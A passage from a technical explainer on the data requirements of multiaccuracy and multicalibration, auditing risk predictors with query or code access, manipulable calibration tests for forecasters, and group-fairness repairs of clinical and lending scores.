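The lower bound does come from counting candidates. Suppose the tests can tell M′ candidates apart, meaning the MDA between any two is above 2ε. Then no output can be within ε of two of them, so the learner needs a different output for each. A learner with n examples sees one of at most 2ⁿ patterns of yes-or-no outcomes, so it has at most 2ⁿ possible outputs, and n must be at least about log₂ M′. A million such candidates require at least 20 examples.

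The upper bound counts tests that can be distinguished by their results on the candidates, and the lower bound counts candidates that can be distinguished by their results on the tests. Hu and colleagues prove that the logarithms of the two counts agree up to a factor of about 1/ε² and a change of margin, so either count determines the amount of data needed up to powers of 1/ε. Their proof is unusual because it derives a geometric fact from learning theory, using the fact that a valid lower bound on the number of examples can't exceed a valid upper bound. The result resembles a conjecture that Albrecht Pietsch made in 1972, which omits the factor of 1/ε² but covers only convex, symmetric sets. Hu and colleagues show that the factor is nearly unavoidable for general classes.

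Both counts depend on the candidates as well as the tests. In the earlier example, every candidate gives 0 on the settled half of the population, while the probabilities on the uncertain half could be anything. Suppose each half contains 500,000 distinct cases. The class of tests confined to the settled half and the class confined to the uncertain half then both have a fat-shattering dimension of 500,000, but they require different amounts of data. For a test confined to the settled half, E[f(x)p(x)] is 0 whatever the candidate, so one representative covers all such tests. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the learner needs no examples. For the tests confined to the uncertain half, the learner must estimate 500,000 unrelated probabilities.

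A designer can therefore save data in two ways, by dropping tests or by establishing in advance what the truth looks like where the tests apply. The fat-shattering bounds don't reflect the second saving because they allow any predictor as the target. Hu and colleagues left open how to characterise how much data is needed when the candidate targets are limited but the distribution of cases is unknown. Hu and Peale took up that problem in 2023 with a "mutual" fat-shattering dimension, which depends on both the tests and the candidate targets, as Noarov and Roth (2026) note in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*.

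### When dropping tests makes learning harder

With a fixed tolerance, dropping a test never increases the amount of data needed, because any predictor that passes the longer list of tests also passes the shorter one. Hu and colleagues found that dropping a test can increase the amount of data needed in the agnostic setting, where the target may lie outside the candidate class and the learner's MDA must come within ε of the best candidate's. Dropping tests may lower the learner's MDA, but it may also lower the best candidate's, which makes the standard stricter.

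The example has one special case, which makes up a third of the population. The other two thirds are spread evenly over all strings of m bits. Two candidates both give 1/2 to every string, but one gives 0 to the special case and the other gives 1. The target gives 1/2 to the special case and follows a hidden rule on the strings, based on a secret set of positions. In the "even" version of the rule, the outcome occurs exactly when the string has an even number of ones in those positions. In the "odd" version, it occurs exactly when that number is odd.

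If the class contains every test, the MDA is the average error. Both candidates are off by 1/2 on every case, so the best candidate's MDA is 1/2. A predictor that gives 1/2 to every case has an MDA of 1/3, so the learner can beat both candidates without any data. For other targets, the learner may have to estimate the probability of the special case, but the number of examples this takes does not depend on m.

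We now keep only 2^m of the tests, one for each set of positions. Each test gives the special case weight 1. It gives a string weight 1 if the number of ones in the test's positions is even and −1 if it is odd. In the even version, the candidate that gives 1 to the special case now does well, with an MDA of 1/6. On the test for the secret set, its error on the strings contributes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, but its overestimate on the special case subtracts 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, leaving 1/6. On every other test, the errors on the strings average to zero, leaving only the 1/6 from the special case. By the same reasoning, the other candidate has an MDA of 1/6 in the odd version.

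With ε = 1/8, the learner must reach 1/6 + 1/8, or about 0.29. The predictor that gives 1/2 to everything still has an MDA of 1/3, so it no longer qualifies. Raising the prediction for the special case helps in the even version and hurts in the odd one, so the learner has to find out which version holds or learn something about the rule. Random strings help little with either. After n of them, there are usually 2^(m−n) sets of positions that still fit the even version and just as many that fit the odd one. Hu and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least m − 20 examples to succeed with probability 2/3. For strings of 1,000 bits that is at least 980 examples, and the number grows without limit as the strings get longer.

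The candidate with an MDA of 1/6 beats the constant predictor, whose MDA is 1/3, only because the smaller class of tests lets the candidate's errors cancel. Its predictions are no more accurate than before.

The difficulty disappears if the target is a weighted average of the candidates or, more generally, of the candidates and their negatives. Hu and colleagues' earlier bounds then apply unchanged. It also disappears under a looser standard. Their covering method guarantees an MDA of at most three times the best candidate's plus ε, with the usual amount of data, even when the target is outside the class. In the example, this standard is 3 × 1/6 + 1/8 = 0.625, which the constant predictor meets easily. A designer can also avoid the problem by fixing an absolute tolerance for each serious error, as for the road detector.

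### The rates proved in 2026

For a finite list of tests, a learner can avoid the 1/ε⁴ in the analysis of multiaccuracy boost even when the distribution of cases is unknown. Noarov and Roth proved in June 2026 that about (log K)/ε² examples are enough for any K tests, up to another logarithmic factor. Lu and colleagues give a matching lower bound, which they credit to Gibbs and Tibshirani, so no learner can do much better in general. The bound uses lists of K tests on a population of only about log K distinct cases. K tests are enough to control the average error on such a small population, so the learner must again estimate every probability separately.

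Noarov and Roth's result also covers tests that depend on the prediction as well as the case and the outcome. Calibration requires such tests: among cases that receive the prediction 0.3, about 30% should have the outcome. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a chosen collection, which takes many more tests than multiaccuracy. At tolerance ε, a predictor needs about 1/ε distinct values. A group's calibration error is the sum of the absolute errors at those values, so measuring it takes one test for each way of assigning plus or minus signs to the values, or about 2^(1/ε) tests per group. With G groups, the logarithm of the number of tests is about log G + 1/ε, so by the formula for a finite list, the number of examples needed is about (log G + 1/ε)/ε². This is about 1/ε³ unless G is enormous.

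Randomised predictors had already achieved this rate, but they can give two identical patients different risk scores. Noarov and Roth were the first to achieve this rate with a deterministic predictor. The best earlier method for deterministic predictors needed about 1/ε⁶ examples.

For tests that don't see the prediction, removing the randomness is easy. The advantage depends only on the average prediction in each case, so one can report that average instead. Calibration is harder. Noarov and Roth illustrate this with two equally common cases, where the outcome never occurs in the first and always occurs in the second. A randomised predictor gives the first case 1/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise 2/3. It gives the second case 2/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise 1/3. When it predicts 1/3, the outcome occurs with probability exactly 1/3, and the same holds for 2/3, so it is perfectly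 calibrated. But if one draws a prediction for each case once and keeps it, the calibration error is at least 1/6. Averaging doesn't help either, because it gives 4/9 and 5/9 to cases whose true probabilities are 0 and 1.

Tossing the coins once does little harm when every case is rare, because the deviations average out over many cases. When a case is very common, the learner can estimate its probability directly. Cases in between are harder. For each case that recurs in the data, Noarov and Roth compute a confidence interval and keep the randomised predictions close to it. More common cases get narrower intervals, so the coin tosses have less effect where a single toss would otherwise matter more. The learner can then toss the coins once without losing the guarantee.

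In November 2026, Lu and colleagues found a natural requirement for which randomness does save data. It combines multiaccuracy with calibration over the whole population, which is weaker than multicalibration but enough for many of the same purposes. A randomised predictor can round a score up or down with probabilities that preserve its average, and with a well-chosen grid the calibration errors from rounding largely cancel between neighbouring values. A deterministic predictor can't do this and needs more data. The table gives the rates when the number of tests or groups is at most a fixed power of 1/ε, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

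| Requirement | Examples needed | Increase when ε becomes ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy, or any other finite list of tests | 1/ε² | 100 times |
| Multiaccuracy and overall calibration, randomised predictor | 1/ε^(5/2) | 316 times |
| Multiaccuracy and overall calibration, deterministic predictor | 1/ε^(8/3) | 464 times |
| Multicalibration, either kind of predictor | 1/ε³ | 1,000 times |

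A designer who can do without calibration in every group needs less data by a factor of about 1/ε, or roughly 100 at a tolerance of 0.01. These are worst-case rates, and much less data may be enough for an easy population. The designer still needs a smaller tolerance when the serious cases are rare.

The algorithms behind these rates keep a running weight for every test or group, which is impossible for a class such as all circuits of 1,000 gates. A practical learner would instead run an optimisation routine that searches the class for the test that fails worst. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) works out how much data such a learner needs. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, the counterpart of the fat-shattering dimension for tests with weights of 1 and −1. A learner with unlimited computing power can achieve multicalibration with about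 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples. A learner that can access the class only through a reasonable number of these searches can do it with about d/ε³, and when d is at least about 1/ε (and at most some fixed power of it), no such learner can do substantially better. If d is 1/ε², for example, the first learner uses about 1/ε⁴ examples and the second about 1/ε⁵.

Okoroafor also shows that checking a predictor can be harder than learning one. For some classes, the search routine is fast, so a learner can use it to produce a multicalibrated predictor efficiently. But for these classes, even approximating the multicalibration error of a predictor supplied by someone else is NP-hard, so under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can do it for every predictor.

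## A medical board auditing a survival predictor

A designer has to decide which errors to test for and how much of the predictor the tests may use. Dwork and colleagues explain the second decision with a medical board that audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years under a given treatment. The board receives historical patient files with either real or simulated outcomes, and the program passes if the board can't tell which.

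The board might have only the patients' files and outcomes. It might also have the program's prediction for each of those patients, or be able to query the program about any other patient, real or invented. With the fullest access, the board can read the program's code.

### Errors that each kind of access exposes

The board can detect a wrong average from files and outcomes, without knowing any individual prediction. If the program gives patients over 70 an average survival chance of 60% but only 40% of them survive, the board can find the difference by counting the survivors over 70.

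Now suppose that every patient's true chance is 1/2, but the program gives 1 to a random half of patients and 0 to the rest. In any sizeable group that a simple rule picks out, about half the members get a 1, so the average is right and a board with only files and outcomes finds nothing wrong. A board that also has the predictions can accept a file when the prediction is 1 and the patient died. This never happens with simulated outcomes, but it happens in a quarter of the real files, so the advantage is 0.25. (These two kinds of access correspond closely to multiaccuracy and multicalibration.)

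Querying a predictor can reveal errors that a calibration check would miss. Suppose half the files carry an administrative code A and half a code B, and the code has nothing to do with survival. Under each code, half the patients have a true survival chance of 0.8 and half have 0.4, but telling them apart takes a calculation far too large for any of the board's tests. The program does the calculation for patients with code A and gives 0.6 to everyone with code B. Since 0.6 is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, the program is calibrated under both codes. But a board that can query the program can take a patient with code B, change the code to A and get a new prediction. If it is 0.8, the original prediction was too low. The program does the hard calculation, so the test itself can be small. A test that accepts such patients when they survive has an advantage of 0.05, because they make up a quarter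 of the population and their true survival chance is 0.2 higher than predicted.

This only works if the board chooses its query after seeing the patient's file. Dwork and colleagues prove that a larger collection of ordinary tests can replace any queries made beforehand. Suppose the board questions the program for as long as it likes, keeps 20 bits of notes and then loses access to the program. There are about a million possible sets of notes, so the board could instead use a million versions of each test, each with a different set of notes built in. By the union bound, estimating all these advantages to within 0.01 takes only about 277,000 more examples.

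Some errors can be detected only with the code. Suppose the program does the hard calculation for every patient, but its last line replaces both 0.8 and 0.4 with 0.6, so every query returns 0.6. A board with the code can delete that line, run the rest and accept survivors whose hidden score is 0.8. Patients with that score make up half the population, so the advantage is 0.1. The test must be large enough to run the program, so Dwork and colleagues let the size of such tests grow with the length of the code.

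### The price of passing

For tests that use only files and outcomes, the repair procedure gives a predictor of size on the order of s/ε², where s is the size of the circuits that compute the tests. The same size is enough for tests that also use the sampled predictions, because a wire can carry the current prediction for the patient to each test the procedure adds.

Each query that a test makes about a different patient needs its own copy of the current predictor. If a test makes up to q queries, and each repair runs the test once for each of the two possible outcomes, the repaired predictor can contain 2q + 1 copies of the old one. With a tolerance of 0.1 and perfect estimates, Dwork and colleagues' version of the procedure makes at most 33 repairs. If the tests make no queries, the final circuit has at most about 100 times as many gates as a single test. With ten queries per test, each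 repair can make the circuit 21 times larger, so 33 repairs could make it more than 10⁴³ times the size of a test.

| What a test may use | Size of a predictor that can pass |
|---|---|
| Files and outcomes, with or without the sampled predictions | On the order of s/ε² |
| Up to q queries about any patients | s times q to a power of order 1/ε² |
| The code, if a test's size may grow as a fixed power of the code's length | The length of a patient's file raised to a power that is itself exponential in 1/ε² |

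Even when the tests can query the predictor or read its code, the predictor's required size doesn't depend on how complicated the true probabilities are. Code access doesn't always require such a large predictor. If the size of the tests grows only as about the square root of the code's length, a predictor of size on the order of s/ε⁴ is enough.

These figures are upper limits, and a better procedure might produce smaller predictors. But Dwork and colleagues also prove that some populations require a very large predictor if a common belief about networks is correct. The belief is that counting the cliques of k points (sets of k points that are all connected to one another) in a network of n points takes time that grows as n to a power proportional to k.

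The proof uses an artificial population in which each case is a network and the outcome depends on how many cliques it has. The relevant cliques have three points in the first group of cases, four in the second, and so on. A small test can check outcomes in the second group by querying the predictor about the first, because a four-point clique is a point plus a three-point clique among its neighbours. Another small test checks five-point cliques the same way, using four-point ones. A predictor that passes all the tests must be able to handle the largest cliques. The tests take only about n³ time, but any predictor that passes them takes time that grows as n to a power proportional to 1/ε.

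A second proof relies on a weaker assumption, that efficient randomised algorithms can't solve every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory. But it needs a much smaller tolerance and a population from which nobody can draw cases efficiently.

### The argument for giving auditors query access

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at the very least be able to query the programs they audit, and they mention the risk predictors that many American courts use. The theorem supports this, because it shows that auditors with limited computing power can find some errors only by querying. The board would lose this advantage if the vendor let it query the program for a day before handing over the patient files and allowed no queries after that.

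But the theorem establishes only that such populations exist. It gives no reason to think that cancer patients resemble a collection of networks whose outcomes are clique counts, and how often queries would expose errors in real survival predictors is an empirical question. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the benefits of access outweigh its drawbacks, such as the risk that queries reveal private data or trade secrets. Auditors may also want queries for reasons that don't depend on the theorem, such as checking whether a prediction changes when they change only a patient's race.

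The same result also means that a regulator can't reasonably require a program to pass every small test with queries, because for some populations no computationally feasible program could. A regulator would do better to name particular tests and have some evidence that a program can pass them.

### How a forecaster with no knowledge can pass

A program that passes an audit may still have errors that no test in the class detects. Research on weather forecasting, which began well before outcome indistinguishability, shows that a developer can even pass without knowing anything about survival.

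Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who announces a probability of rain every day can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, even without knowing anything about the weather. They wrote up the result in 1991 but did not publish it until 1998. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

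The forecaster has to randomise. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, an adversary who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points.

Hart's 1995 proof treats forecasting as a game against an adversary, the "rainmaker", who can react to all past forecasts but has to choose today's weather without seeing today's forecast. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could work out the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest of 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%. Rounding adds at most 5 percentage points to the calibration error. Over 1,000 days, chance adds at most another 5 on average, so the expected error is at most 10 points.

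The forecaster doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, if a player in a finite game has a good enough reply to each randomised strategy of the opponent, the player also has a single randomised strategy that is good enough against all of them. So some forecasting strategy keeps the expected error to 10 points over 1,000 days, whatever the weather. In general, N³ days are enough for an error of 1/N. This proof doesn't construct the strategy, but other researchers have found explicit strategies.

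Stricter versions of calibration don't solve the problem. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a result that a forecaster without knowledge can be calibrated in the long run on the days selected by each rule a computer could use, such as even-numbered days or days after two dry ones.

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a much more general result. It covers any test that ends after a fixed number of days and gives anyone who reports the true probabilities at least, say, a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Some randomised strategy gives a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather at least the same chance of passing such a test, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

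The proof is again a minimax argument. If a rainmaker chooses at random between several weather processes, the result is another weather process with its own true probabilities. A forecaster who knew how the rainmaker was choosing could announce those probabilities, and the test would have to pass that forecaster. Keeping the test secret doesn't help against a single forecaster, because a random choice among fair tests is itself a fair test.

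Later work extended the result to tests with no fixed end, provided that they use only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that occurred. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni covered tests that must reject a bad forecaster at some finite time but can wait forever before passing a good one, and Eran Shmaya removed the finite-time requirement. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, write that a test that can be manipulated in this way has "essentially no capacity to reject a strategic expert".

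Someone without knowledge can make forecasts that match the record. As Foster and Vohra explain, calibration guarantees that past forecasts will eventually look consistent with past outcomes, but not that the next forecasts will match what happens next.

### Why the board is harder to fool

The medical board's audit satisfies Sandroni's conditions. It ends after a fixed number of patients, and if that number is large enough, a predictor that gives the true probabilities almost always passes. So if a developer could predict one patient at a time, and learn each outcome before making the next prediction, some strategy would pass the audit without any medical knowledge. The board prevents this by requiring the developer to submit a complete predictor before learning any of the audit's outcomes. This protection would be lost if the audit used old files whose outcomes the developer could look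 up.

The board can also use the fact that the patients are independent draws from one population. Suppose every patient has the same chance of survival, and the board knows that it is either 20% or 80%. A forecaster can start at 50% and move towards 20% or 80% as outcomes come in. These forecasts are the true probabilities for a process in which a coin toss at the start decides between the two rates, so a test that must pass the true probabilities of every process has to pass them. But the board can require a single number in advance, and any number will be off by at least 30 percentage points under one of the two rates. The minimax argument fails because a mixture of the two permitted processes is not itself permitted.

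*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) assumes only that the order of the outcomes carries no information, which is weaker than assuming independence. Under this assumption, it constructs a test that an informed expert is likely to pass and that no uninformed expert can be sure of passing.

Other tests are hard to fool even without such restrictions on the data, but they use forecasts for sequences of outcomes that never occurred. A judge therefore needs the whole forecasting method, not just its daily announcements, much as the board needs to ask about patients who aren't in its files. Foster and Vohra explain that these tests are impractical because some rely on disputed axioms of set theory and others may take an extremely long time to reject a forecaster without knowledge.

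Limits on computing power offer another way out. Sandroni's theorem shows that a successful strategy exists, but it places no limit on how much computation the strategy takes. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, construct a simple test based on factoring, which works as follows:

1. Read the sequence of outcomes as a number followed by a list of possible factors.
2. If the list isn't the number's correct prime factorisation, pass the forecaster.
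3. If it is correct, find the probability that the forecaster gave to this list, given the number.
4. Fail the forecaster if that probability is below 5%, and otherwise pass.

A forecaster who reports the true probabilities fails only when something with a true probability below 5% happens, so the chance of failing is below 5%. To pass on every sequence, a forecaster must give the correct factors of any number a probability of at least 5%. Anyone could then factor the number by repeatedly drawing lists of factors from the forecasts, which would take about 20 attempts on average. No publicly known method can factor large numbers efficiently on an ordinary computer. Fortnow and Vohra also give a test that doesn't depend on factoring. To pass it, the forecaster would have to solve every problem that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, which researchers believe is even harder.

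Like the clique population, this example is contrived, because real rainfall doesn't encode the factors of large numbers. It still has a practical lesson. Foster and Vohra suggest being sceptical when a forecaster passes a test that is vastly simpler than the forecaster itself.

A judge can also compare rival forecasters. Suppose it rains every other day, and one forecaster always says 50% while another correctly alternates between 0% and 100%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster separately on the days when the other makes a given forecast. On the days when the second forecaster says 100%, the first says 50% and it always rains, so the first fails. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) notes that a forecaster who knows the true process is certain to pass, whatever the others do, and that one who knows nothing can pass only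 under a topologically small set of processes.

The medical board could use a second, independently developed program in the same way. In the example with codes A and B, a second program that did the hard calculation for everyone would expose the error without any queries. The board would only need to check the patients to whom the first program gives 0.6 and the second gives 0.8.

However, comparison works best when at least one rival is well informed. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Olszewski and Sandroni on tests designed to select a forecaster who knows the truth. If none of the forecasters knows it, they can pass with false forecasts, even without coordinating. Similarly, proper scoring rules can rank two forecasters, but the best achievable score depends on how unpredictable the weather is, which the judge doesn't know.

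### When developers know the tests

A developer who knows the board's tests can run the repair procedure against them before the audit. This isn't cheating in itself, because each repair brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities in squared distance. Publishing the tests can therefore improve the program by showing developers which errors the board cares about. The procedure works even for tests that need a predictor to query, because Dwork and colleagues use the current version to answer the queries in each round.

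Publishing the patients' outcomes would ruin the audit, because a program could then memorise the files, giving 1 to every patient who survived and 0 to every patient who died. On those files p(x) − o would always be 0, so every test would have an estimated advantage of exactly 0, even if the program were worthless for new patients.

Repeated audits on the same files can leak the outcomes more gradually. Suppose the board has 100 tests and, like the delivery firm, needs about 166,000 examples to estimate every advantage to within 0.01 for one predictor fixed in advance. Now suppose the developer may fail 20 times and try again. If the board only answers "fail", the developer can't use its answers to choose between repairs, so the board has to allow for just 21 predictors. By the union bound, about 227,000 patients are enough for all of them. But if the board names one failed test each time,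 and says whether the predictions were too high or too low, it can give 200 possible answers per round. The last submission could then be any of 200²⁰ predictors, and the board needs about 2.3 million patients for the same guarantee.

So the feedback most useful for repairs also uses up the audit data fastest. A board that wants to give detailed feedback can use fresh patients for every audit. It can also borrow methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any one file can affect the answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used such methods to reduce the data that repeated repairs need.

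Even with fresh patients, a developer who only wants to pass has no reason to correct errors that the tests don't measure. To discourage this, the board could publish 100 possible tests and secretly choose ten to run, but a program that fails just one of the 100 would still have a 90% chance of passing. Running all 100 takes only about 46,000 more patients than running ten at the same accuracy, so a board with plenty of patients has little reason to run only some of them.

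The board can also add information the developer didn't have, such as a new blood measurement for each patient. Tests that use the measurement may reveal errors that no test could have found in the old files. Dwork and colleagues point out that the developer can keep repairing the existing program using the richer files. The limit on total repairs still applies, so new measurements can expose large errors only a limited number of times.

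## Patient and borrower groups as tests

Suppose a lender predicts how likely each borrower is to repay. The predictions are off by 1 percentage point on average for a majority group with 90% of the borrowers, and by 40 points for a minority group with the other 10%. The average error over all borrowers is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9 points. A predictor that was off by 4.9 points for every borrower would have the same average error, but its error for the minority group would be 4.9 points instead of 40.

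Fairness researchers deal with this by choosing a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requiring the predictions to be right in each one. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, give compact definitions of the two main standards. Let S(x) be 1 if borrower x belongs to the group S and 0 otherwise, and let o be the outcome. A predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance ε if every group in the collection satisfies

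|E[S(x)(p(x) − o)]| ≤ ε.

It is multicalibrated if every group satisfies

Σ_v Pr[p(x) = v] · |E[S(x)(p(x) − o) | p(x) = v]| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all the values v that the predictor gives.

The left side of the multiaccuracy condition is the advantage of a test with weight S(x). The test for a group therefore accepts when a member of the group repays. A multicalibration test assigns a plus or minus sign to each predicted value. It accepts members who repay at the plus values and members who default at the minus values. Rothblum notes in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* that this translation preserves complexity, so the tests are easy to compute if group membership is.

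### What splitting by predicted value reveals

A group's own average can hide an error of 40 points. Suppose the minority borrowers are of two kinds.

| Minority borrowers | Share of all borrowers | Predicted chance of repaying | True chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 5% | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Second half | 5% | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

The average prediction for the minority is 0.7 and 70% of them repay, so the multiaccuracy test has an advantage of 0. Splitting the group by predicted value separates the underestimates from the overestimates. Each half then contributes 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to the multicalibration sum, and the total of 0.04 equals the minority's full contribution to the average error. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that a predictor can have exactly the right average in every group and still fail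 the paper's version of multicalibration at a tolerance of 1/3.

Splitting by predicted value without splitting by group isn't enough either. Suppose 84% of majority borrowers and 44% of minority borrowers with a score of 0.8 repay. If nine in ten of these borrowers belong to the majority, 80% repay overall and the score looks perfect, although it is 36 points too high for the minority. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 finding by Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors that the calibration of a system for identifying high-risk patients differed by race. When a threshold on the score decides which patients get extra care, such differences can affect who gets it.

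Errors can still cancel out among members of a group who receive the same prediction, as they did for the patients with code B. Detecting these errors requires testing on a narrower group, such as minority borrowers who have held the same job for five years.

The multicalibration sum can also be small when a group has a large error at only one score. Suppose the lender uses 100 scores equally often. At each score, a different group makes up half the borrowers and repays 20 points less often than predicted, while the other half repays 20 points more often than predicted. If each group's average is right at the other 99 scores, its sum is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001. The predictor passes at a tolerance of 0.01, even though every score has a group whose predictions are 20 points off. Dwork, Lee and their co-authors define a stricter standard based on the worst group at each score. They show that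 an ordinary multicalibrated predictor can meet it after rounding, if its original tolerance was small enough.

### Repairing clinical risk scores

The medical board's survival program was hypothetical, but researchers have repaired real risk scores in this way. Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, adapted the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues to two established scores. They applied the Pooled Cohort Equations, which predict cardiovascular disease, to 1,021,041 patients, and FRAX, which predicts bone fractures, to 1,116,324. They defined groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. According to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, each group had at least 5,000 members, and the researchers held out 30% of the data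 for testing.

Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups. In preliminary results, the team measured calibration by the ratio of average predicted risk to the actual rate of events, which is 1 when the two match. For the cardiovascular score, the ratio was above 1.49 in a fifth of the groups and below 0.81 in another fifth. After the repair, these thresholds were 1.07 and 0.97, and the score ranked patients by risk as well as before. In the published study, the repair reduced the variance of this ratio across groups by 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and 94.3% for the fracture score.

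These figures describe group averages, so by themselves they are evidence of multiaccuracy rather than multicalibration. The test patients and the patients used for the repair also came from the same Israeli healthcare organisation, Clalit Health Services. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such repairs still work when the population changes. One experiment simulated a change of place and time, and the other a change caused by migration. In the new populations, the repair reduced the average error of the group averages by 71.8% and their variance by 70.7%.

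A predictor can sometimes be repaired for a group without any labelled patients. When COVID-19 reached Israel, Clalit had no individual records of patients with the disease, but there were published fatality rates by age and sex. These rates are enough for multiaccuracy, because the advantage of a group's test is the absolute difference between E[S(x)p(x)] and E[S(x)o]. A healthcare organisation can calculate the first average from its own membership records, and the second is the group's share of the population times its fatality rate.

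Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, began with a model of severe respiratory infection and sepsis, using data on 1,050,000 Clalit members, and then adjusted its predictions to match published COVID-19 fatality rates. Clalit started using the model around mid-March 2020, just before Israel's first COVID-19 death. Care providers phoned members with a predicted risk of at least 10% about social distancing and remote medical services. Doctors also used the model to reconsider whether high-risk patients should be treated at home.

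The researchers later checked the model on 4,179 patients, of whom 143 had died. A risk threshold of 5% marked 15% of the patients as high-risk, including 88% of those who died. The criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention covered 98% of the deaths but marked 40% of the patients. A randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor about 94% of the time. The average age was 80 for the patients who died and 43 for the survivors, so age alone would separate many of them, and the 94% figure doesn't measure the repair. The original predictions were too low for these patients and the adjusted ones were much closer, which is better evidence for the repair.

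A repair corrects a score without explaining why it was wrong. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjust a score for a new population without looking for the cause of the error. One of its examples is the Framingham heart disease model, which was developed on a mostly white population and overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. The researchers who found these overestimates corrected them without discussing why they happened.

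The cause matters most when the outcome data are biased. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that a predictor can be accurate on biased data but wrong about the real population, in ways the data cannot reveal. If hospital records miss half of the heart attacks in a group with poor access to care, a predictor that matches the records will estimate the group's risk at half its true level. It will pass every test that uses those records, and adjusting a correct predictor to pass them would make it worse. Lenders have a related problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

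### When ordinary training is enough

Fitting a new model to better data may make a repair unnecessary. The PREVENT equations, a newer set of cardiovascular scores, come from data on about 3.3 million American adults. According to the medical reference site MDCalc, they rank patients about as well as the Pooled Cohort Equations and are better calibrated.

Hansen and colleagues tested how often a group repair improves on ordinary training. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine data sets. Five were tables of personal or financial records, and the other four were images or text. Each data set had between 10 and 20 overlapping groups. A repair needs examples that the model hasn't already fitted, so they usually held some out of the training data. They compared the repaired models with models trained on the full training set.

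On the tabular data, the repairs produced no statistically significant improvement for simple neural networks. The results below, from a survey of medical expenditure covering about 11,000 people, show the calibration error in the worst group, with overall accuracy in brackets. The repair shown is the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues at its best settings. Isotonic regression is a standard method that adjusts the scores without changing their order or using the groups.

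| Model | Ordinary training | Group repair | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.089 (86.4%) |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 (86.6%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.097 (86.3%) |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 (85.7%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.218 (84.7%) |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 (71.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.122 (83.1%) |

The repair helped only the models that ordinary training had left badly calibrated, and isotonic regression did almost as well for naive Bayes. The repair figures are the same in every row, presumably because the best setting used all the data for the repair and none to train the original model. Hansen and colleagues repeated the experiments on tables with different groups and reached much the same conclusions.

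Mortgage applications were an exception. There, group repairs reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. For the neural network, reserving 40% of the data for the repair gave the lowest group error, but reserving 10% gave the highest accuracy, so a lender that wanted the lowest group error would lose about 2% in accuracy.

Repairs were also more useful for images and text, where they reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The largest reduction, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for a classifier of tissue images. For a model that detects toxic comments, the error fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it more, to 0.032.

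The argument that the repair procedure must stop also helps explain why ordinary training does so well. Suppose a group makes up a share γ of the population and its predictions are too low by α on average. Raising them all by α lowers the whole predictor's squared error by γα². If training has minimised squared error over a set of models that includes the corrected predictor, no such improvement can remain. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves a result of this kind for neural networks, but Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note that the result doesn't establish which groups a network of a given size will cover.

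The size of γα² suggests which errors ordinary training might leave uncorrected. If a minority of 10% has scores that are all 40 points too low, the improvement from correcting them is 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016, and training is unlikely to leave an error that large. For a group of 0.5% whose scores are 10 points too low, the improvement is 0.00005. Hansen and colleagues used no groups smaller than 0.5% and defined them by simple features or combinations of features, so their finding is strongest for groups that are fairly large and easy to describe. For such groups, a lender or hospital with a well-trained model should measure the group errors before setting aside data to repair them, because the errors may be too small to be worth repairing.

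### Group repair at Meta

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, report a more favourable experience from Meta, the owner of Facebook. They found that many of its engineers struggled to say which groups they wanted to protect. MCGrad therefore asks only for a list of features, such as age and country, and searches for the groups itself:

1. Train a series of small decision trees to correct the current predictions, using the features and the current prediction as inputs.
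2. Add the corrections and rescale the result slightly.
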